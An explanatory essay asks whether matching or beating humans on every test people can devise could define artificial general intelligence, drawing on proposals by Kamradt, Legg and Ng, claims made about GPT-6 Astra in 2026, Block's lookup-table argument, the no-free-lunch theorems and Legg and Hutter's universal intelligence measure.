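# Can beating humans on every test we can devise define general intelligence?

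## The proposal that winning every test is general intelligence

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a machine with general intelligence at or above the human level. "General" refers to the breadth that lets a person learn a language, drive a car and plan a holiday, whereas a chess program only plays chess. Definitions differ beyond this point, and many depend on an account of what intelligence is or what it would do to the economy. Under the tests-only criterion, which needs neither, a system has general intelligence if and only if it matches or beats humans on every test people can devise.

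AI researchers adopted the term AGI around the turn of the century because they felt their field had narrowed to single tasks such as chess, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell recalls in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, suggested the term to a colleague, Ben Goertzel, as the name of a field of study. Legg says in Google DeepMind's *The Arrival of AGI with Shane Legg (co-founder of DeepMind)* (2025) that people online then began asking when AGI would arrive. The term came to mean a kind of machine, which needed a definition.

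Some early definitions of general intelligence relied on a single test. Goertzel and colleagues suggested in 2012 that a robot should go into an average American house and work out how to make coffee, according to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *What is AGI?* (2013). But someone may build a machine for that test alone. Legg makes this objection to the idea that an AGI should be able to turn a stake of money into a million dollars, because a trading algorithm might do that and be able to do nothing else. The obvious solution is to require a machine to pass all the tests.

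### The proponents' versions

The plainest statement of the proposal comes from Greg Kamradt, president of the ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that runs puzzle tests that are fairly easy for ordinary people but have been hard for machines. In an interview for Scientific American's *AI's Achilles Heel*, Kamradt gave two definitions of AGI. The first is a machine that learns as efficiently as a human, an idea the foundation's co-founder François Chollet had already formalized. The second, which Kamradt called "observational", is that AGI is here once nobody can find any more "problems that humans can do" and machines cannot. He added that there is no AGI as long as anyone can still find such a problem, which makes the definition an "if and only if".

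Kamradt measures machines against people because people are the only demonstrated case of general intelligence, according to a summary of one of his talks by AI Engineer (2025). This comparison also gives test-builders a goal, which is to find problems that people can solve and machines cannot.

In *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence*, the machine-learning researcher Andrew Ng (2026) proposes a "Turing-AGI Test" in which a judge designs several days of work and does not reveal it beforehand. The candidate, either a machine or a skilled professional, works at a computer with a browser and video calls. The job might be to train as a call-centre operator, then take calls and get feedback. A machine passes if it does the work as well as the skilled human. Ng objects to ordinary AI tests because their makers fix the questions in advance, so developers end up tuning their systems to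 them, at least indirectly. His own test covers only one job set by one judge, not every test, but the secrecy is meant to compensate, since a machine has to be ready for any job the judge might set.

Legg told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)*, that by AGI he means a machine that can do the sorts of cognitive things people can typically do. His check for it has two stages. The machine first takes a broad suite of tests with known human scores. In the 2025 interview with Google DeepMind he imagined thousands of them, and a machine that falls short of the human score on any one fails. A team of people then has a month or two to find a cognitive task that people can typically do and the machine cannot, and they may look inside the system. If they find none, Legg would say the machine is an AGI. He concedes that no suite will ever cover everything people can do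 and that an undiscovered gap might remain, but he told Patel that at that point, "for all practical purposes, you have an AGI."

Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, gave a looser version at Stanford in March 2024. Asked how long it would take to build computers that think like humans, he replied that it depended on the definition. If the computer industry were given a list of "every single test that you can possibly imagine", he said in remarks that TechCentral carried, AI would do well on all of them within about five years. The forecast assumed that definition, and Huang did not say it was the right one. SIEPR's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang* (2024), the host institute's account, reports that he was unsure whether such a machine would match the human mind and quotes him as saying "you need to know what the definition of success is."

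### The claims of September 2026

Two and a half years later Huang dropped the condition. On 3 September 2026 OpenAI released a model called GPT-6 Astra. Its president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that he personally believed the company had reached AGI, left it to users to decide whether Astra qualified, and ended with "Welcome to the AGI era" (Fried, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*). *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) quotes a press account in which Brockman was asked whether this was a formal declaration. He answered that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract, as it once had in OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft, and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Within days Huang announced that "AGI has arrived" (Revell, 2026, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*). TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived,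 again, and again he's selling GPUs* counts this as his second such declaration of the year, and its headline points to his commercial interest.

A week after the release, the AGI Society, which publishes on research in the field, examined both statements in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026). It found that neither man had named a definition, a test or a threshold of evidence. Because no generally accepted test for AGI exists, the society compared Astra's results with the many tests that researchers have proposed over the decades.

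Critics objected on two different grounds. In Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026), Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, said he was confident that people would find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra cannot. His objection relies on Kamradt's converse, by which one such failure is enough to reject the claim. Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, rejected the method itself, arguing that a high test score cannot by itself show that a machine has crossed into another category of intelligence. Johnson's objection would apply even if nobody found the failures Walsh expects.

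### What a test record can be

A driving test illustrates the difference between an ability and the tests used to measure it. The licensing authority wants to know whether a learner can drive safely in general, including at night, in rain and in unfamiliar towns. Nobody can observe that ability directly. Psychologists call an attribute like this, which a test is meant to measure, a *construct*. The authority gives the learner a theory paper, a set of hazard videos and forty minutes on the road with an examiner, then combines the results. A set of different tests used in this way is called a *battery*.

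*Construct validity* is the degree to which evidence and theory support reading the result as a measure of the construct. If a driving examiner always uses the same route and a learner has rehearsed it fifty times, passing depends a good deal on memory of that route, so the result has less construct validity as a measure of driving skill. *Predictive validity* is the degree to which a score predicts performance outside the test, such as whether people who pass with fewer faults go on to have fewer crashes. A measure can have predictive validity without construct validity. For example, age predicts crashes, since young drivers have more of them, but it does not measure driving skill.

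All of this also applies to *benchmarks*, the standard sets of tasks, with scoring rules, that researchers use to compare AI systems. Mitchell doubts the bar exam's predictive validity for machines, because a machine may not be able to do what a person with the same score could do. Johnson's complaint concerns the construct, since she sees no definition of AGI stable enough to measure Astra against. Psychologists had this problem long before. Legg and Hutter (2007) open their paper on machine intelligence with the psychologist R. L. Gregory's remark that "no one is quite certain of what intelligence is", or of what the available tests measure.

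Passing a driving test can play three roles. In law, it is part of the *definition* of a qualified driver, so a critic may say that the test is a bad one, but not that someone who meets every legal requirement is unqualified. An insurer might instead treat a pass as *sufficient evidence* of a further fact, the ability to drive safely, and accept being wrong occasionally. A nervous parent might treat it as an encouraging *sign* that still leaves plenty of doubt.

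For machines, write G for "this system has general intelligence" and R for "it has won every test so far". R is a sign of G if the record is more probable with general intelligence than without it, that is, if P(R|G) is greater than P(R|not G). It is sufficient evidence if P(G|R) comes close to 1. Bayes' rule connects the two:

P(G|R) / P(not G|R) = [P(G) / P(not G)] × [P(R|G) / P(R|not G)]

Someone who gives a machine one chance in ten of having general intelligence has odds of 1 to 9. If the machine's test record is five times as probable with general intelligence as without it, the odds become 5 to 9, or about 36 per cent. For the probability to reach 99 per cent, the record would have to be 891 times as probable. Whether the record is merely a sign of general intelligence or sufficient evidence for it therefore depends largely on how easily a machine without general intelligence could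 achieve the same record. If winning every test defines general intelligence, this question cannot arise, because a machine that wins them all and lacks general intelligence is a contradiction in terms.

Some proponents use the tests to define general intelligence, and others use them as evidence of it. Kamradt's observational definition, as worded, does the former. Legg defines AGI by what a machine can do and uses the tests to find out, so for him one failure proves a machine is not AGI, while a clean record is sufficient "for all practical purposes". Ng defines AGI separately, as AI that can do any intellectual task a human can, and offers his test as a way to check claims against that definition. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of the AI companies, and the policy researcher Miles Brundage drew up ten varied tasks and proposed to count success on eight as strong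 evidence of generality, the AGI Society notes. The ARC Prize Foundation is far more cautious about its own benchmark than about its definition. After Astra nearly completed that benchmark under one of two test set-ups, the foundation said it was "not claiming that it is AGI", The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports.

Some people reject the "only if" half. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google told Musser, in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, that AGI arrived with the first large language models, which were barely articulate but could take on an open-ended range of requests. On that view, a machine can have general intelligence and still lose to people on nearly every test.

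### "Every", "humans" and "beating"

Whichever role the record plays, its content depends on three words that the proponents use loosely.

"Every test" might mean every test on today's list, which anyone can check and developers can prepare for. Kamradt and Legg instead mean every test people will devise, so the outcome depends on who is searching and for how long. Legg specifies a team and a month or two, while Kamradt sets no deadline. Suppose the testers run out of ideas in March and somebody thinks of a new test in June that the machine fails. Taken literally, the definition implies that the machine was an AGI in March and stopped being one in June, though nothing in it changed. Saying instead that people were mistaken in March would make the test results evidence of general intelligence rather than its definition. If "will devise" means at any time in the future, nobody could ever confirm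 that a machine has passed. The widest reading covers every possible test, including those no human would think of, and is a mathematical definition rather than a practical one.

The proposal also tacitly excludes physical tasks such as making coffee. Legg asks for cognitive tasks, and Ng's candidate is a remote worker without a webcam. Mitchell told Scientific American that as machines kept struggling to handle objects, common definitions of AGI lost their connection with the physical world and came to cover what a person can do at a computer with an internet connection.

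The proposal also depends on which humans the machine must beat. Legg chooses the typical person, because a higher bar would exclude many people whom everybody regards as generally intelligent. Marcus, in *No, Virginia, AGI is not imminent*, objected that this lowers the goal, since people are bad at multiplying long numbers and nobody would buy a calculator that was merely better than average. Legg has since separated "minimal AGI", which does what people typically can, from "full AGI", which covers the whole range of human cognition, including creating new physics and great symphonies. *A Definition of AGI* uses a "well-educated adult" and Ng a skilled professional, both of which fall between Legg's two levels. The researcher Tom Davidson, quoted in New Savanna's *A useful definition of AGI (artificial general intelligence)* (2022), asks for performance "as well as any human" on virtually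 any cognitive task. No single person meets that standard, since the best chess player and the best tax lawyer are different people.

Even on one test, the bar depends heavily on which humans a machine has to beat. When the ARC Prize Foundation gave its second set of puzzles, ARC-AGI-2, to 400 people, the average person scored 66 per cent, Kamradt told Scientific American, but the pooled answers of five to ten people contained every correct solution. A machine that scored 80 per cent would therefore beat the average person but lose to a small group. The foundation included only puzzles that at least two people had solved, according to ARC Prize (2025), which is closer to the group standard. For the next set, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* measured Astra's efficiency against the median tested human. Because "humans" is plural, Kamradt's phrase "problems that humans can do"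 might also cover what humanity does together over decades, such as building up a science.

"Beating" humans could mean winning on every test or winning on average. Suppose people score 70 on each of ten tests. A machine that scores 95 on nine of them and zero on the tenth averages 85.5, well above the humans, but Legg would fail it because of the zero. Marcus and Brundage's standard of eight out of ten falls in between, since a machine could score zero on two tests and still meet it. Averages also combine breadth with level of performance, which Musser treats as separate dimensions. A pocket calculator, for example, is superhuman but narrow. Huang spoke only of doing "well", which need not mean beating anyone.

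Price and speed may count too. Davidson's machine must cost no more than the person would, and Goertzel told Musser that Astra does only what he could do himself, but faster. It also matters whether a single system did the work. Around the time of the AGI claims, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. OpenAI said that an internal model stronger than Astra generated the proposed proof, and that the company then used Astra to formalise and check it. Outside experts had not yet examined the proof when the AGI Society wrote. The society would not credit Astra with the stronger model's work, because abilities spread over several systems do not necessarily belong to any one of them.

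## Thought experiments: can test performance be what intelligence is?

The idea that a measurement can define the thing it measures owes much to physics. The Harvard physicist Percy Bridgman created pressures nearly 100 times higher than anyone had before, and all the existing gauges broke down. He had to develop new ones, and began to wonder what a concept means when there is no way to measure it. In 1927 he wrote that "we mean by any concept nothing more than a set of operations", chiefly the operations of measuring it, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Operationalism* (2009). Philosophers call this doctrine *operationalism*.

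In 1923 the psychologist Edwin Boring defined intelligence by test performance, writing in *Intelligence as the Tests Test It* that "Intelligence is what the tests test." He called this a narrow definition and a point of departure, to be kept "until further scientific observation allows us to extend the definition". He also wished psychologists had chosen a more technical word, because people ordinarily mean much more by intelligence. Some competent army surgeons had scored low on the tests, and he thought no less of them as surgeons.

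Operational definitions are clear and easy to check, but a strict one leaves no way to question whether a test is any good. The philosopher Donald Gillies pointed out that if the measurement method defines the concept, the method is automatically valid. A driving examiner who always used the same route would have a perfect test of driving skill, because driving skill would be whatever that route tested.

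The standard objection is that each new test then defines a new concept. Bridgman accepted this as a starting point. We measure a room with a ruler and the distance to the moon by timing light, and for him these were two concepts of length. He let them share a name where their results agreed, but only for convenience. He granted that two methods might measure the same thing, but thought scientists had to demonstrate it. The philosopher Carl Hempel replied that such caution would give science endless concepts of length and temperature, and that scientists need to be able to change how they measure something as they learn more about it. If a test were the whole definition of intelligence, two different tests could never measure the same thing, and a psychologist who replaced a bad question would be defining a new concept instead of improving the test. Each new set of ARC puzzles would define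 a new kind of general intelligence, so nobody could call it a better test than the last.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that by the 1950s many psychologists had moved to a looser version, using several measures of one concept and treating each as a provisional indicator of it. Under this version, the tests no longer define the concept.

### Turing's case for judging by performance

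In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), the mathematician Alan Turing made the best-known argument for judging a machine by its performance. He thought that answering the question "Can machines think?" by studying how people use the word "think" would reduce it to an opinion poll, so he replaced it with a game, now known as the Turing Test. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine in another room and tries to tell which is which. Turing predicted that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying the machine correctly after five minutes of questioning.

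Turing thought the imitation game was a fair replacement for the question "Can machines think?" Its questions and answers can cover almost any field of human endeavour, and his examples include a sonnet, a sum and a chess problem. Typing the answers keeps looks and physical strength out of the test. He also argued that a critic who demands more than good performance should doubt that other people think, since nobody can feel another person's thoughts. In practice we follow what he called "the polite convention that everyone thinks", and he saw no reason to drop it for a machine that converses equally well.

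His third reason is that an examiner can ask follow-up questions. Oral examinations are used to find out whether a student understands a subject or has learnt it "parrot fashion". Turing imagined questioning a machine about a sonnet it had written, which compared someone to a summer's day. The examiner asks whether "a spring day" would do as well, the machine answers that it wouldn't scan, and the examiner then suggests a winter's day. An examiner who can choose each question after hearing the last answer is much harder to prepare for than a fixed set of questions. Ng's secret job and Legg's team of searchers rely on the same advantage.

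The philosopher Ned Block later called Turing's proposal an especially influential "behaviorist definition of intelligence", but Turing's own claim was weaker. He treated passing the test as sufficient for thinking but not necessary, since he conceded that a machine might think very differently from us and do badly at the game. On BBC radio in 1952 he said that asking whether a machine could pass was "not the same as 'Do machines think'", but near enough for the purposes of the discussion. The computer scientist Drew McDermott quotes this remark in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test* (2013) and finds it hard to believe that anyone would defend the test as a definition.

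### A machine that only looks up its answers

In 1956, Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, and John McCarthy, a founder of AI, pointed out that someone could in principle build a machine with a stored response to every possible input. They wrote that such a machine would satisfy Turing's definition but "does not reflect our usual intuitive concept of thinking" (quoted in Shieber 2007, *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*).

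Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) works this out in detail. Suppose a test lasts an hour. A typist can type only so much in that time, so the number of possible conversations is enormous but finite. A very large team of programmers lists every conversation in which one party's remarks are all sensible. To keep the replies convincing, they answer as one particular person would, such as Block's Aunt Bertha. A machine stores the list. When the interrogator types a sentence A, the machine finds the conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B. When the interrogator replies with C, the machine finds the conversations that begin with A, B and C, and types the fourth sentence of one of them. It continues this way until the hour is up.

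A tidier version stores a tree of replies, with one reply for each remark the interrogator might make at each point. If the interrogator had only three possible remarks per turn, a two-turn conversation would need 3 + 9 = 12 stored replies, and a ten-turn conversation would need 88,572.

Because each reply depends on the whole conversation so far, the machine will seem to remember what the interrogator told it, and even to learn. If the interrogator explains a new card game in the tenth minute, the replies stored on that branch are ones that somebody who had just heard the rules might give. The machine can therefore handle secret or novel questions, as long as the programmers know the maximum length of the test. Block extends the idea to a robot with cameras for eyes, since a camera of a given resolution can take only a finite number of different pictures in an hour.

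Block says the machine "has the intelligence of a toaster", because the wit in its replies belongs to the programmers who wrote them. He compares it to a man called Jones who plays brilliant chess against two grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. Once we know this, we stop thinking Jones is a genius. Block concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the processing that produces it, so no description of behaviour alone can define intelligence.

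Whether this persuades you depends on what you think intelligence is. Shieber, a computer scientist, contrasts faking a cold with faking fluency in Italian. A child can fake a cold by coughing, because a cold is a matter of germs, but nobody can fake fluency through an hour of perfect Italian conversation, because speaking it that well is what being fluent means. Block thinks intelligence is like the cold, while the philosopher Daniel Dennett thought Turing's test "plenty strong enough". *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a published reply to Block, accepts that his machine lacks intelligence but attributes this to its linguistic behaviour rather than its internal processes.

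### How large the table would be

Block used an estimate by the psychologist George Miller and colleagues that English has about 10^30 grammatical sentences of twenty words. He assumed, arbitrarily, that 10^15 of them make sense. An hour's conversation might contain 100 sentences, which gives

(10^15)^100 = 10^1,500

possible conversations. The tree is smaller, because the programmers write only one reply to each remark. If the interrogator types half of the 100 sentences, it has about (10^15)^50 = 10^750 branches.

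McDermott made a more careful estimate. He let the interrogator type up to 500 characters per turn, mostly words from a list of the 10,000 most common, which allows about 10^367 different remarks. Fifty exchanges then allow (10^367)^50, or 10^18,350, different sequences of remarks. (McDermott gives 10^17,500, but the difference hardly matters here.) For comparison, the volume of the observable universe is about 10^185 cubic Planck lengths, and a Planck length is about 10^-35 metres.

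So nobody could build such a table. In *There Can Be No Turing-Test--Passing Memorizing Machines*, Shieber (2014) calculated the longest test a memorizing machine could pass. People speak about 200 words a minute, and he allows 5 bits of information per word, or 16.7 bits a second. A table for a test of t seconds therefore needs about 2^(16.7t) entries. Shieber then assumes, very generously, that the machine can store one bit in every cubic Planck length. A memory the size of the universe would hold about 5 × 10^183 bits, or 2^610, and solving 16.7t = 610 gives a test of about 37 seconds. If the universe were ten times as old, the limit would rise by just over half a second.

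Even this limit is too generous, because an answer from the far side of such a memory would take billions of years to arrive at the speed of light. If the answer must arrive during the conversation, as Shieber requires, the limit falls to about 27 seconds. For a device a mile in radius that stores a terabit per cubic centimetre, it is under six seconds.

Block replied that he only needed the machine to be logically possible. A definition has to hold in every case we can coherently describe, including physically impossible ones. If a definition of life made paper clips alive, we would reject it without waiting for a theory of biology. This seems right about definitions, but the table does little to weaken the case for treating test results as evidence of intelligence, because nobody will ever meet a machine that passed an hour-long test with such a table.

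Block also speculated that a much smaller machine might be enough, with a few stored trees and some conversational tricks, because most people are not very impressive in conversation. McDermott replies that no known tricks would substantially reduce a number like 10^17,500. Shrinking the table enough to build it would require solving the hard problems of how people use language and keep track of a topic, and the result would no longer be obviously unintelligent.

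McDermott doubts the toaster verdict as well. Suppose scientists write a compact program that models a human mind, and a second program automatically expands it into a table by working out every response in advance, so no team of writers composes the responses. McDermott argues that anyone who credits the compact program with mental states should credit the expanded version too, since it is the same program after optimisation. Block would presumably disagree, because he thinks his machine is unintelligent due to its elementary processing, however the table was filled in. He says it would be just as unintelligent if it came into being by cosmic accident.

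### From performance to capacity, and to compactness

Before describing his machine, Block strengthens his opponents' definition of intelligence. In the crudest version, a system is intelligent if it passes the test. But a device that types at random might pass once through extreme luck, and an intelligent system might fail because of faulty equipment. The next version therefore requires a *disposition* to give sensible replies. This still excludes an intelligent machine that believes it would be better off looking stupid, so Block replaces the disposition with a *capacity*, which a system can have without using.

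He also requires the system to be able to reply sensibly to any remarks, "whatever they may be", so the definition no longer depends on anyone thinking of clever questions. This definition is much better than the one he started with, but the lookup table satisfies it.

One could exclude the table by requiring the machine to be compact. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson discusses this requirement in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011). Complexity theorists distinguish tasks that need time or memory growing *polynomially* with their length n, like n² or n³, from tasks that need time or memory growing *exponentially*, like 2^n. The table's size grows exponentially with the length of the conversation. A program that stays small while conversations get longer must be doing something other than storing answers. According to the argument Aaronson reports, the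 only way we could explain its success is that it represents abstract concepts and can learn and reason, much as a mind does.

Aaronson takes this argument from earlier critics of the philosopher John Searle, though people often credit him with it. Oddly, it implies that two programs with exactly the same behaviour could differ in whether they are intelligent, or even conscious, just because one is exponentially larger. Aaronson finds this extremely interesting but says he is reluctant to take a position on the argument. His own, narrower point is that, since a finite table could pass, anyone who claims that a computer cannot pass must say something about the resources it would need.

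Block raises two difficulties for the compactness requirement. First, our own brains may only postpone exponential growth long enough to get through an ordinary life. If so, a strict requirement would make us unintelligent, and a lax one might let some version of his table back in. Second, a machine could imitate you by calculating the path of every particle in your body. Its task would not grow exponentially, since it would solve the same equations over and over, but Block suggested that it would not be thinking. He suggested the same of a robot that works out your replies from a theory of your psychology, though Shieber reports that he has since said this last claim goes too far.

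Compactness is a fact about how a machine works, so anyone who adds it to the tests-only criterion agrees with Block that beating humans on the tests is not enough.

### When the testers change and the machine does not

Suppose two laboratories have identical copies of one machine. Testers at the first find a task that people can do and the machine cannot, while tired testers at the second find none. If beating humans on "every test we can devise" defines general intelligence, and "we" means whoever is doing the testing, then the second copy has general intelligence and the first lacks it. Pooling the two teams solves this case, but it does not help if the pooled team devises a test the machine fails three months later. And if nobody could devise any tests, even a pocket calculator would meet the definition.

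Block made a similar complaint about human judges. He thought it silly to let the question of whether a machine thinks depend on how gullible its interrogators are. In the 1960s, for example, the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum wrote a short program that imitated a psychiatrist by picking out key words. If you typed that your father was afraid of everybody, it would ask what else came to mind when you thought of your father. Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it in private.

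AGI is a comparison with humans, so a defender might answer that it has to depend on something outside the machine. But this only explains why it depends on how well people perform, not why it should depend on which tests we can devise. Whether you are taller than the average person depends on other people's heights, but not on who measures you.

The best repair is to define general intelligence as the disposition, or capacity, to match or beat humans on any test that someone could set, whether or not anyone ever does. We could also define it in terms of an ideal tester who overlooks nothing. A failure found late would then show that the machine had lacked general intelligence all along. This definition doesn't depend on particular testers, and it is close to what Legg seems to have in mind when he worries about undiscovered gaps.

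But the repaired version has several drawbacks. One is that nobody could ever confirm that a machine meets the definition. Kamradt's version was attractive because we could tell that AGI had arrived when we searched for failures and found none. Under the repaired version, finding none is only evidence that it has arrived.

Anyone who defines intelligence as a capacity also has to choose the conditions under which a system counts as having it. Block points out that a careless definition would give Jimmy Carter the capacity to bear children, because there is a possible world in which surgeons have given him a womb. For an AI system, one would have to specify which tools, memory and prompts it may use, and whether what it could do after further training counts. GPT-6 Astra's results on the ARC benchmark depended on the set-up, so this is a practical problem as well as a philosophical one.

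The definition also depends on which tests the ideal tester sets. If the tester sets every possible test, nothing could pass, for mathematical reasons. If the tester sets only tests that reveal general intelligence, the definition is circular, because choosing them requires already knowing what general intelligence is. Using "any test that a human could devise and a typical human could pass" avoids both problems fairly well, but it would still count Block's table as generally intelligent if the tests have a maximum length.

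### Failing for being different

The lookup table wins without being intelligent. Conversely, Robert French argued in 1990 that an intelligent non-human could fail tests like Turing's, because they can require human peculiarities. Shieber calls French's views "particularly trenchant" and considers it uncontroversial that passing the test isn't necessary for intelligence.

Turing noted that a man pretending to be a machine would give himself away at once by being slow and inaccurate at arithmetic. It would be strange to conclude from this that the man can't think. A machine pretending to be human has the reverse problem. McDermott describes an interrogator who asks Aunt Bertha to add 347 and 702 and then to divide 40,803 by 203. To pass as Aunt Bertha, a program has to pause before it answers, and longer for the division than for the addition. It also needs false memories of a human life,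 such as having eaten strawberries and cream, though neither the pauses nor the memories make it any better at thinking.

Block imagines Martians who trade with us, write for our journals and enjoy our films, but whose minds work quite differently from ours. He thinks calling them unintelligent would be crude chauvinism. A sufficiently determined tester could still find a question that the Martians would not answer in a characteristically human way.

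Turing could accept this, because he claimed only that passing was sufficient. It is a problem for the tests-only criterion, because under its "only if" half a single loss disqualifies the machine. If "every test" includes tests of how human an answer sounds, people can always construct one that they will win. We could exclude such tests as unfair, and Legg's restriction to cognitive tasks excludes some of them, but a pause before a difficult sum is in some sense cognitive too. To decide that the correct answer is relevant and the pause isn't, we need some idea of general intelligence that doesn't come from the tests. Psychologists have a related worry about *measurement invariance*, which is whether a test relates scores to ability in the same way for two groups.

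### Tests as evidence

In 1976 the philosopher James Moor proposed treating the Turing Test as "a source of good inductive evidence" that a machine thinks, not as a definition of thinking. He also objected to Turing's claim that the question of whether machines can think was too meaningless to discuss, because if it were, we could not judge whether the test was a good replacement for it. According to Shieber, the evidence has to support two separate steps.

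One step is to infer a machine's general capacity to answer questions from the answers it has given. Shieber shows that this inference can be strong when the questions are a random sample. If a machine can answer fewer than half of all possible questions, the probability that it gets more than three-quarters of k random ones right is below e^(−k/16). This bound is about 1 in 500 for 100 questions and shrinks exponentially as the number grows. But people don't choose tests at random, so the bound does not apply directly to a record of wins on the tests they devise.

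The other step goes from the capacity to intelligence, and the philosopher Douglas Stalker objected to Moor on this point in 1978. Stalker argued that the step depends on intelligence being the best explanation for the machine's success, and that a better explanation is that the machine follows a particular computational procedure. Moor replied that intelligence explains the success at least as well. The two explanations may be compatible, since a machine could be intelligent because of the procedure it follows.

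Shieber's calculations help Moor by ruling out one rival explanation of a machine's success, since no physical machine could get through a long conversation by looking up every reply. Shieber says that this defeats only Block's argument and that another argument against the test might succeed. For example, a machine might do well because of narrower abilities that happen to cover the tests people have set.

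Moor also allowed that new evidence could change the conclusion, which a definition would not permit. When we learn about Jones's comic book, we change our minds about his chess, although his moves against the grandmasters are still as good as they were.

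## Mathematical results: all possible tests, and samples of them

No machine could match or beat humans on every possible test, because anyone with a copy of the machine can write a test that it fails. Suppose the machine always gives the same answer to the same question. A tester offers the copy a red button and a blue button, and it presses red. The tester then sets a test with the same two buttons and makes blue the correct answer, so the machine fails and anyone who presses blue passes. This also works against a smarter machine, since the tester can run a copy of that one too before choosing the correct button. If a machine chooses at random, the tester can make its less likely button the correct one, and it then passes at most half the time. With ten buttons, it passes at most a tenth of the time.

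Other tests favour a particular person. For example, a test could consist of 100 pairs of paintings, where the correct answer for each pair is the painting Maria prefers. If her tastes are steady, Maria scores 100. A machine can tie with her only by predicting every choice, and it can never beat her.

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, prove a general version of this. For any *policy* (a complete rule for choosing actions), they construct "buddy environments" that reward it and punish policies that depart from it. Any policy that outperforms even a foolish one in one computable environment must therefore do worse than it in another. A machine could match Maria on every possible test only by acting exactly as she would, and it would then lose to her brother on tests that reward acting as he would. Maria would lose those tests too, so on this reading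 no human has general intelligence either.

A proponent who excludes such tests as unfair has to say which tests count, and how much.

### No free lunch

The simplest choice is to count every possible problem equally. David Wolpert proved in 1996 that, with this weighting, all learning methods do equally well on average. In 1997, he and William Macready proved the same for methods of searching for a good solution. Computer scientists call these results the *no-free-lunch theorems*.

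Suppose there are three lights in a row, each on or off, and you predict the third after seeing the first two. There are eight possible rows. Predicting that the third light will always match the second is right for four of them, and always predicting the opposite is right for the other four. No rule does better, because each pattern of the first two lights occurs once with the third light on and once with it off. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) notes that assuming all problems are equally likely already implies that you can learn nothing about unseen cases from the ones you have seen.

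The example of the red and blue buttons shows only that every machine fails somewhere. The theorems also show that if all possible problems are weighted equally, each method's losses exactly balance its wins, so an average score over them could not distinguish a highly intelligent system from random guessing. In *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, Wolpert (2020) imagines a scientist who tries several learning methods on fresh data and then adopts the one that did worst. Averaged over all possible problems, this scientist does as well as a colleague who adopts the one that did best.

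The theorems do not show that general intelligence is impossible, or that machines can't beat people on the problems people meet. Wolpert himself says they are no argument for treating all problems as equally likely. According to Igel and Toussaint's *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, all search methods tie if and only if the problems are equally likely and shuffling the values in any of them produces another problem in the set. For example, if the problem is to find the highest point on a map, shuffling the heights turns the hills into noise, which looks nothing like a real landscape. Igel and Toussaint think the kinds of problem that matter in practice are unlikely to meet the condition.

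Real problems have patterns. A standard measure of pattern is *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a string of data. A trillion zeros have low complexity because a short program can print them. Most strings have no description much shorter than themselves, and at most about one in 500,000 random strings can be shortened by 20 bits. But *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) shows that real datasets compress well.

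Wolpert warns that a patterned world is not enough, because it only helps a method that suits its patterns. Goldblum and colleagues try to show that neural networks do suit them, because the networks favour simple patterns too. They turned tables of data on airline delays and advertising clicks into images and gave the images to networks designed for photographs. The networks still learned rules that held for new cases.

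So there is a good case for ignoring most possible tests, but we still need a way to weight the rest.

### Weighting the tests by simplicity

Legg and Hutter weight them by simplicity. They take intelligence to be the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and they turn this into a formula for what they call *universal intelligence*:

Υ(π) = Σ_μ 2^(−K(μ)) V_μ^π

- π is the agent, a rule that takes everything seen so far and chooses the next action.
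- μ is an environment, which receives the agent's actions and returns observations and rewards. Almost any game or exam fits this description.
- V_μ^π is the total reward the agent can expect to earn in that environment. Legg and Hutter require that the total never exceeds 1.
- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, in bits.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight, which halves with every extra bit.
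- Σ_μ adds up the results for all computable environments that respect the limit on rewards, and Υ is the agent's score.

Legg and Hutter favour simple environments because they want to reward agents for preferring simple explanations, as IQ tests do. An intelligent person asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8 says 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also fits the first four numbers, but it gives 58 as the fifth.

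To see how the sum works, suppose there are only two environments, loosely based on two of Legg and Hutter's. Switch rewards the agent for pressing a different button from last time. Slide rewards the agent for going down a slide, but not for the climb it has to make first. If describing Switch takes 3 bits and describing Slide takes 5, their weights are 1/8 and 1/32. An agent called Sprinter quickly learns the rule in Switch but never plans ahead, so it earns 0.9 in Switch and 0.2 in Slide. An agent called Planner earns 0.4 in Switch and 1.0 in Slide.

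Υ(Sprinter) = 0.9/8 + 0.2/32 = 0.119

Υ(Planner) = 0.4/8 + 1.0/32 = 0.081

Planner has the better plain average, 0.7 against 0.55, but Sprinter has more universal intelligence because it does better in the simpler environment.

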